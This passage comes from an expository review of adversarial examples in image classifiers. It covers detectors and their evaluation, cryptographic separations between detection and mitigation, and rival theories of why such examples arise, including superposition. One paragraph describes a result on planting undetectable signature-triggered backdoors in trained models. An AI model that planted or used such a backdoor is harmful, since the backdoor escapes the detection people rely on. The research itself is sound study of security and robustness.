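| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The two exceptions are a statistical test by Roth and colleagues (2019, third row) and a detector by Jha and colleagues (2019, fifth row) that uses attributions. Their claimed results were below the record for classifiers, which makes them less suspicious but not necessarily correct.

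Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported that their detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST, at a false positive rate of up to 20% and an L2 budget of 8.9. This is impossible, because the average MNIST digit is much less than 8.9 away from the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can replace a 3 with a genuine 7, which no detector could recognise as altered. They also claimed at least 56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, when the best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10% at a budget of 2. Raghuram's team had tested an adaptive attack, but apparently a weak one.

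Tramèr chose the detectors partly because their results were easy to convert into robust accuracy, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate for all detectors. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, but he treated their results as if they described the worst case. In those cases, the theorem mainly shows how far the worst case must be from what the developers measured. Re-evaluations in 2017 and 2020 had already broken many of the 14 completely, which supports his view that the comparison is a good early warning.

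### What the slow classifier leaves open

The classifier in the theorem is too slow to use. When the detector rejects a CIFAR-10 image, the classifier has to search all the images within 4/255 of it for one that the detector accepts, and there are far too many to check. A gradient search might find one, but it isn't guaranteed to when the detector is a neural network. The theorem therefore allows fast, robust detectors to exist even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to use.

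Tramèr doubts that computing power alone can make classifiers robust, though he says he does not know. He argues that robust classifiers seem to lack data, not computing power. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but this is hard to extend to new images. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that, for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computing power it has. Tramèr's theorem turns a detector into a robust classifier without using more training data, so a very good detector would mean that computing power alone could overcome what looks like a shortage of data.

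This argument fails for some artificial tasks. Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Garg and colleagues (2020) constructed problems where learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. A fast detector for such a problem would imply only a slow classifier, which is consistent with that hardness, so the theorem does not show that detection is hard there.

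Certified defences, whose robustness has a mathematical guarantee, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32% respectively. The agreement is suggestive, but Tramèr concedes that the theorem means less here because more computing time could plausibly improve a certificate. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a classifier by checking every possible perturbation.

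The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, violates this inequality, so the theorem does not apply to patches.

### Results from cryptography

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, removed the problem of slow computation by comparing detection with a different task, mitigation. In their setting, a trainer publishes a model and an attacker replies with any inputs, not just slightly altered ones. A defender using detection succeeds if it flags every input the model gets wrong. A defender using mitigation may also work out a new answer, and succeeds if that answer is right or the input is flagged. All parties have limited computing power, and the defender uses far less data than it took to train the model.

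For classification, a detector and a mitigator can each be converted into the other without much extra time or data. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns the model's own label along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs the mitigator and flags the input if the mitigator flags it or disagrees with the model. This works because an input has only one correct label, so if the two labels differ, at least one is wrong. In tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing text, two different answers may both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed such a task where, under several cryptographic assumptions, mitigation is possible and detection is not.

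Their equivalence does not settle whether a fast detector can be turned into an equally fast classifier that labels every input, because the mitigator may refuse to answer. Tramèr's theorem does not settle this either, and the question remains open. Tramèr thinks such a conversion is unlikely, at least by his method.

The more recent *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* describes a classification task on which detection is also provably infeasible. The task uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each natural input consists of a public key, an unencrypted bit, and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The correct label is the bit, so a classifier can read it from the input. An attacker encrypts one random bit and leaves another, chosen independently, unencrypted. The correct label is now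 the bit that was encrypted, and the classifier is wrong half the time. A detector would have to break the encryption to notice the mismatch.

The example proves that no method can make detection possible for every classification task. We can conclude much less from it about photographs, which contain no encrypted labels. People can usually see what an altered photograph shows, and Tramèr takes this as evidence that some efficient process is robust to small perturbations of natural images.

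Related work studies models that someone has deliberately made vulnerable, unlike the other networks in this section, which are vulnerable even though they were trained honestly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) start from a 2022 result that an adversary can plant undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models. As Gluch and Goldwasser describe it, the person who trains a network can arrange for any input to become adversarial once someone embeds a small digital signature in it. Nobody who can only query the network can find the backdoor.

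### Detectors since 2025

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested a detector in the way that Carlini and Wagner had asked for. They leave the classifier as it is and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the correct label from attacked images. The attacks used in training are aimed at both networks. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's label, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of natural images. The researchers then attacked the whole system, using 1,000 adversarial examples per test that had already fooled the classifier. These are the shares that also got past the verifier:

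| Data | L∞ attack, budget 8/255 | L2 attack, budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.3% | 37.6% |

More than half of the L∞ attacks succeeded even though the verifier was trained on L∞ attacks. It was not trained on L2 attacks, and it stopped almost none of them on the two sets of small images. It did better against them on STL-10, possibly because those images are larger, so the same L2 budget allows less change per pixel.

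These modest results are easier to believe than those in Tramèr's survey. By his formula, the CIFAR-10 figures for the L∞ attack give a robust accuracy with rejection of about 30% at 8/255, far below the 79% that a classifier had reached at half that budget. The researchers had also hoped to use activation patterns that distinguish real members of a class from impostors, but these mainly improved accuracy on natural images. Most of the gain in robustness came from training the verifier against adaptive attacks, so the part of the detector that worked best was close to a robust classifier.

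Testing against adaptive attackers has spread to other kinds of detector. *USAD* (2026) introduces a statistical test and evaluates it against an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector made for one network so that it works on another, also includes attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together.

Tests of detectors still rely heavily on fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses networks that score how well an image matches a written description. Its detector looks for unusual patterns in an image's scores across many general descriptions. In the main tests, the attacker knows the network fully but tries only to change the image's label. A separate test covers attacks on the detector.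 *FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers describing its frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, and gives them to a small classifier. It is tested on three standard attacks, including the single-step method. Good results on those attacks do not show how well the detector would perform against an attacker who took the 51 numbers into account.

Another kind of detector, called a stateful detector, records past queries and flags sequences of similar images. It can catch a black-box attacker who improves an image by trial and error, because that attacker has to send the target many similar versions. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS got past its detector only by adding a substantial amount of noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similar noise, but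 this is an inference from the detector's design and the attacks tested. A record of queries also would not help against an attacker who prepares the image on a separate network and sends it to the target once.

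## Do high-dimensional geometry and training data explain adversarial examples?

If no detectable trace separates adversarial examples from natural images, a theory of where they come from might explain why. Szegedy and colleagues, who named them, suggested that adversarial images might be spread among ordinary ones as the rational numbers are among the reals, too rare to turn up in a test set yet close to every point. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a rule for telling positive numbers from negative ones that is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the rule passes any random test, even though it makes errors arbitrarily close to each number tested. The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a rule.

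### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a simple weighted sum can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Suppose a classifier takes 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and labels the picture "panda" if the total is positive. One picture scores +0.5. An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, so together they lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the label changes. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Changing the label would require a drop about sixteen times that large.

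If a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input can change by at most ε, the attack changes the score by εmn, while random changes to the inputs change it by about εm√n. The attack's effect is therefore about √n times as large, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

Many parts of a deep network behave like weighted sums over a wide range of inputs, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore work on deep networks too. Their one-step attack, with a budget of 0.25, made a network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. When they moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the label stayed wrong over a wide stretch.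 This does not fit the idea that errors are scattered among correctly classified inputs like rational numbers among the reals.

The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one would also fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving one deep network's adversarial digits to two simpler models. When both the deep network and a linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. In the same comparison, a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. It also misclassified 55.4% of digits attacked in the same way, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. They acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain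 all the shared mistakes.

### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin objected that the original score also grows with the number of inputs. If the picture in the example had 100,000 inputs of the same kind, the attack would change the score by 100, but the score would have started at 50, so the attacker would gain nothing from the extra inputs. Extra inputs help an attacker only if they add less evidence for the correct label, relative to their weights, than the existing inputs do.

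They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST, enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the altered digits looked much the same.

Linear classifiers can also be free of adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of pictures. The left half was random noise in both, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. They could change its answer only by turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which makes the picture a genuine member of the other class.

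They also disputed Goodfellow's remark that people cannot see what the most damaging perturbation has to do with 3s and 7s. The classifier's weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7, so its perturbations are easy to see and fairly easy to interpret. GoogLeNet's perturbations are invisible and look like noise. Linearity explains the visible perturbations better than the invisible ones that made adversarial examples puzzling.

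Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested whether networks are linear in the region where a one-step attack relies on linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the two researchers found a way to compute every point where a straight line between two images passes from one linear piece to another. The line from an image to its one-step adversarial version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250%. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines. They were therefore more linear than ordinary networks, although the account attributes adversarial examples to networks being too linear.

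These measurements refute the strict version of the account, in which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same flat piece. A looser version could still hold, because a single step can succeed as long as the loss keeps rising along the line, even if it rises unevenly. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that gradient-based explanations also assume local linearity, so the question matters for explanation too.

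### Boundaries close to the data

The half-and-half pictures were safe because the classifier's boundary ran midway between the classes. For most networks, the boundary is very close to the images. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced DeepFool, an attack that estimates this distance. It treats the boundaries around an image as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. GoogLeNet's labels changed after a perturbation of about 0.2% of the image's L2 length, compared with 2% to 3% for CIFAR-10 networks and 10% to 20% for MNIST networks.

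In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the decision boundaries near different images often face the same way. They computed single perturbations, of at most ten steps out of 255 per pixel, that each changed a network's labels for between 78% and 94% of photographs. Random perturbations chosen from the 100 most common boundary directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of the images, compared with about 10% for random perturbations in general. This supports Goodfellow's view that a perturbation's direction matters more than the starting image, but it doesn't explain why the boundaries lie where they do.

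Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when a classifier's boundary lies at too slight an angle to the data. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so we can picture them as a sheet inside a much larger space, with one class at each end. A boundary that cuts straight through the sheet separates the classes and stays well away from most images. A boundary tilted almost flat against the sheet can cross it at the same place and separate the same images, so test accuracy does not reveal the tilt. But nearly every image is then a short distance from the boundary, in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin proved that tilting can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without harming accuracy. In their experiments, classifiers that overfitted their training data tilted the most,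 and stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea with a conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. But overfitting is hard to reconcile with transfer, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already asked why several overfitted networks should make the same mistakes. The evidence from detectors is also mixed. Principal component analysis found perturbations in the directions of least variation on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. However, this method fits only a flat sheet to the images, which may lie on a curved one.

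In 2021 Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a curved version in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. A manifold is a curved sheet of this kind. They suggest that training first brings the boundary close to the whole manifold. It then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, which is easier than moving it a long way, so that it passes just above images of one class and just below images of the other. The shortest path across the boundary is then almost perpendicular to the manifold, so the perturbation does not resemble any change that natural images undergo. In their experiments, attacks confined to an estimate of the manifold needed much larger perturbations than unrestricted ones.

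Nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, so an adversarial example that seems to lie off it may only lie off an estimate of it. Adversarial examples can also occur on the manifold itself, in at least one setting where researchers know it exactly.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then used projected gradient descent to move each point along its own sphere, so that its true label could not change, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was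 1.25 apart.

Errors this rare can be near most points because of a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere. It keeps those errors as far as possible from other points if they all sit in one cap around a pole. But a cap with 1% of the surface has to reach down to a height of about 2.33 × 0.045, or 0.10, where it is close to the crowded band. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

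Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the share of points misclassified and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The trained networks came close to this limit even though their designs differed greatly, so their errors were about as far away as geometry allowed.

The bound applies only to classifiers that make errors, and the spheres can be classified perfectly. A network suited to the task learned to do this when trained on an unlimited supply of points, but with only a million, most of its 500 essential parameters ended up outside the range that avoids errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

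Gilmer's group also found that the bound is of little use for real images. They constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the others. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Geometry would therefore have allowed errors to be about five times as far away, so something about the network or its training brought them closer.

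Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, reached a stronger conclusion that covers perfect classifiers too. In one version, images are points in a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1. If a class's region fills less than half of the cube, a random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

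1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and a distance of 1 would be enough for 99.3% of its images. In a photograph with 150,528 numbers, that distance allows an average change of less than one step out of 255 per number.

Photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pictures, most of which look like static. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured this unevenness in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by fitting a box around each class of images and calculating its volume. For vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average box filled about exp(−80,000) of the cube of all possible images. U is then at least exp(80,000), so the formula gives a negative probability and guarantees nothing. The volumes are rough because the researchers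 had to pad each class to at least 30,000 images with rotated, cropped and filtered copies, but no plausible correction would make the bound informative.

The same researchers tested whether higher resolution makes attacks easier in practice. They shrank photographs of seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures, to four sizes from 64 to 400 pixels across, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. At higher resolutions, they could fool both ordinary and defended networks on 90% of the images with a smaller average change per pixel. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect, but they tested a linear classifier on enlarged images of digits, which contain no more detail than the originals. The newer result makes it hard to dismiss dimension as a cause, but the theorems cannot be the explanation because their assumptions do not hold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether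 the effect comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

A shortage of training examples may also be a cause, since the network that solved the spheres did so only with unlimited data. Schmidt and colleagues made this idea precise in the 2018 proof that Tramèr draws on. Their artificial task has many inputs, each giving a little evidence about the label and a lot of noise.

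Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 3. It uses the values of a single example of the first class as its weights. A new example of that class scores about 10,000, give or take 1,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But the weights include the noise in that one example, so their average absolute value is about 2.5, when without noise it would be 1. An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can lower the score by about 12,600, which makes it negative and reverses the answer. If the weights are instead the average of four examples, their noise is halved, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 7,300, which is too little to change the answer.

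Schmidt and colleagues studied a task with the noise set so that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, however many inputs there are. They proved that the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, whichever learning method one uses. In a second task, where each input takes only two values, a classifier that rounds its inputs needs no extra data to be robust. They suggested that this is why robust training works better on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

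Later results point in the same direction. By 2024, the best CIFAR-10 networks, trained on many millions of additional generated images, reached about 74% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, up from 45.8% for Mądry's. These networks were also much larger, so the gain is not due to data alone.

### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues explained adversarial examples by patterns in the data rather than by flaws in the network. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, a pixel that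 averages 0.005 brighter than grey in one class and 0.005 darker in the other is useful, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.01 can make it indicate the wrong class on average. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalise it for using such patterns.

If ordinary data contain both kinds of feature, it should be possible to separate them. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10:

1. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training, on the assumption that it uses mostly robust features.
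2. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original.
3. They gave the new image the original's label and trained a fresh network on the new images in the ordinary way.

The fresh network classified about 85% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, its accuracy fell to about 48%, compared with about 4% for a network trained on the original images. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the new images instead, the fresh network's accuracy on unaltered images was about 88%, but it had almost no resistance to attack. The training method was the same in each case, so the difference came from the images.

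Their second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and computed a small perturbation that made the network give that label. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5.
3. They stored the altered image with the target class as its label. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
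4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks simply mislabelled. In one version the target class was random, so what people saw in a picture told them nothing about its label. In another, every class moved to the next one in a fixed order, so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to be wrong every time. Both versions taught the new network to classify ordinary images, on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes:

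| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% or 11% of the time. Only the perturbations connected the altered dogs to the label "cat", so the perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in real pictures of cats. The researchers also compared several network designs and found that those that learned more from such a training set were fooled more often by adversarial examples made on the first network, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features.

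### Replies to the feature account

The journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments later in 2019, with replies from the original team. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran designed an attack whose perturbations fool one network but not others trained for the same task. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network did not learn to classify ordinary images. He also trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and some wrong labels in the training set. The network was accurate on new pictures but still had adversarial examples, even though the task contains no useful non-robust features.

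Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They had claimed that adversarial examples can arise from useful features, and they agreed that some arise from faults in a particular network. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to other networks and that networks trained on them learned nothing useful, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. Their reply is reasonable, but it gives up the broad reading of their title, that all adversarial examples come from useful features. A person also can't tell which kind an adversarial example is by looking at the image.

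Goh tested whether the mislabelled images could teach the right classes through robust features instead. A perturbation towards "cat" might slightly strengthen robust cat features, and with random labels a network could learn from that. He trained a simple classifier on robust features alone. It reached over 20% on CIFAR-10 with the random labels, but scored below chance when the labels were shifted by one class. The 43.7% result with shifted labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result with random labels.

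Wallace ran a version of the experiment without perturbations. He collected ordinary images that a network had misclassified, kept the network's wrong labels, and trained a second network on them. The second network also learned to classify correctly. He took this to mean that the labels transfer the first network's behaviour in general, a process called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their result also holds between networks of different designs, which share no parameters, so the labels must transfer patterns in the images that both networks can use. This is close to their original claim, so the two interpretations differ less than they seem to. Under the dimpled-manifold view, another possible interpretation is that the first network's boundary fits the mislabelled set perfectly, so a second network that learns a similar boundary will also classify ordinary images correctly.

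In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues questioned how useful non-robust features are. These features helped networks trained with labels, but were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The researchers suspect the features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" images had little robustness left under a stronger attack, which weakens the first of the two experiments more than the second.

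In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 100 numbers to compress and reconstruct, each serving as a feature. He made 30 of them strong and 70 so weak that small perturbations could swamp them. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting he tried. We would expect this from Ilyas's account, but the strong features were thirty times as large as the weak ones, and the network did not have to classify anything. Elimadi also chose which features would be non-robust, whereas nobody can list the non-robust features of photographs in advance.

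### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different testable predictions about whether adversarial examples transfer, whether perturbations look like noise, and whether more training data helps.

| Account | Transfer | Noise-like appearance | More ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Yes, if networks learn similar weights | Not explained; perturbations follow the weights, which can look meaningful | Little help |
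| Boundary tilting | Only if separate networks tilt the same way | Yes; images hardly vary in these directions | Helps if overfitting causes the tilt |
| Concentration of measure | Not explained; errors are close but need not coincide | Not explained | Helps only by reducing ordinary errors |
| Dimpled manifold | Likely, since all boundaries stay close to the same images | Yes; perturbations point away from natural images | Little help |
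| Shortage of data | Not if the networks saw different examples | Partly; the attack exploits noise in the weights | Helps |
| Non-robust features | Yes, if networks learn the same patterns | Yes; people do not use these patterns | Little help, because the patterns still predict the label |

Transfer is the hardest of these tests. In the task with 10,000 noisy inputs, suppose two learners each see a different example. An attack computed from the first learner's weights lowers that learner's score by about 12,600 but the second's by only about 1,300, because the noise in their weights is unrelated. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found that real adversarial examples often fool networks trained on entirely different images. A shortage of data can therefore explain why a network is fragile, but not why two networks fail on the same picture. Non-robust features and similar weights explain transfer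 better. The two explanations are compatible, since networks may have similar weights because they learned the same patterns.

The appearance of perturbations is less useful for choosing between the accounts. Most ordinary attacks on photographs look like noise, but some perturbations follow the edges of objects, and large groups of people shown perturbed images lean slightly towards the attacker's class. People would have no reason to lean that way if perturbations pointed entirely away from natural images. Their answers are easier to explain if a perturbation towards "cat" contains a pattern that occurs in real cats and that people barely register.

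Extra data has helped mainly when combined with adversarial training, so its benefit does not show which account is right. A non-robust feature remains predictive however many ordinary pictures a network sees, so training discourages its use only when attacks are included. More pictures can then help the network find robust features to use instead, which we would also expect on Schmidt's account.

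None of these accounts describes what happens inside a network when it changes the label it gives one picture. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They find explanations based on boundaries, dimension and non-robust features valuable, but unable to predict much about the form of a particular attack. For example, knowing that a network uses non-robust features is not enough to work out which of them made it label a panda as a gibbon.

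## Can overlapping features inside a network explain them?

Stevinson and colleagues look at how a network stores information between pixels and label in order to predict the form of a particular attack. We can treat the activations of a layer of 512 neurons as one point in a 512-dimensional space. Many researchers who study the internals of networks believe that a property of the picture, such as a curve or a floppy ear, moves this point in a direction specific to that property. They call the property a feature, and the feature's activation is how far it moves the point.

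Features whose directions are at right angles don't affect each other, but a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it is common at the output of image classifiers. ResNet-18, for example, calculates 1,000 class logits from 512 numbers.

### Reading one feature among many

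Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ be its activation. The layer's output h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, a later layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from other features. The overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

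Even a single neuron can store two features if they rarely occur together. Suppose whiskers push its activation up and wheels push it down. A picture with whiskers at strength 0.8 gives a reading of 0.8 for whiskers and −0.8 for wheels. A ReLU, a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, then corrects the reading for wheels to 0. A picture with both at 0.8 gives 0 for each, so the network misses both. But if each feature independently occurs in one picture in a hundred, they occur together in only one in ten thousand. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that such readings become nearly perfect as the features get rarer. Without the ReLU or something similar, at least half the variation in each feature is lost.

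An attacker can create combinations of features that rarely occur naturally. A layer of 51 neurons has room for 102 directions, any two of which overlap by about 0.1, positively or negatively. If an ordinary picture activates five features at strength 1, the interference on any inactive feature is at most 0.5. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.5 from each feature's reading and applying a ReLU. A feature active at strength 1 still reads about 0.5 afterward.

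Now suppose an attacker changes each of the other 101 features by only 0.1, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the reading of the target feature, so together they add about 1.0. After the subtraction, 0.5 remains, as if the feature were present. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel, and the subtraction would remove what was left.

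The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow's linear account, but the weights in his example carry evidence about the label. With overlapping features, the weights are a side effect of fitting many features into too few dimensions, and the features that produce a false reading may be unrelated to the feature being read.

### The first toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, were the first to demonstrate the link between overlapping features and adversarial examples in trained networks. Their networks compressed a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstructed the list. One network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

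The weights show how an attack could work. Without superposition, the network reconstructed the first feature using weights of the form (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so changes to other features had no effect on it. With superposition, the weights were more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number, so every other feature could affect the reconstruction.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, measured by L2 distance. Gradient search often stalled because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, so they calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution for rare features even with unlimited examples. The researchers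 were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks, because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied the amount of superposition by changing the share of features active in the data from 100% down to 10%. When fewer features were active, the networks stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to attack. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 with the kind of attack that Elhage's group had used. A gradient attack gave the same overall trend, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged their features in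 opposite pairs.

This experiment doesn't isolate superposition, because making features rarer also changes the data used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should, if anything, have made the networks look more robust, since fewer ReLUs pass on a gradient when fewer features are active.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse, whether robustness affects superposition, by training toy networks on equal parts ordinary and attacked data. These networks were harder to fool and had fewer features per dimension than networks trained in the ordinary way on equally rare features. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference. Gorton and Lewis believed this was the first evidence that robustness affects superposition, but Elhage's group had already briefly reported that adversarial training reduced superposition. Elhage's group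 had needed perturbations 80% as long as the input to eliminate it completely.

The robust networks were often harder to fool than you would expect from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody can vary superposition directly in an ordinary image classifier, and nobody has a list of the classifier's true features to measure superposition with. Gorton and Lewis therefore looked for signs of it in versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on photographs with different perturbation budgets. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active entries in a much longer list. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one feature.

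The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active entries. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks had less superposition, since a layer with fewer features should be easier to describe. They could not think of another explanation, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether another property of the networks makes their activations easier to reconstruct.

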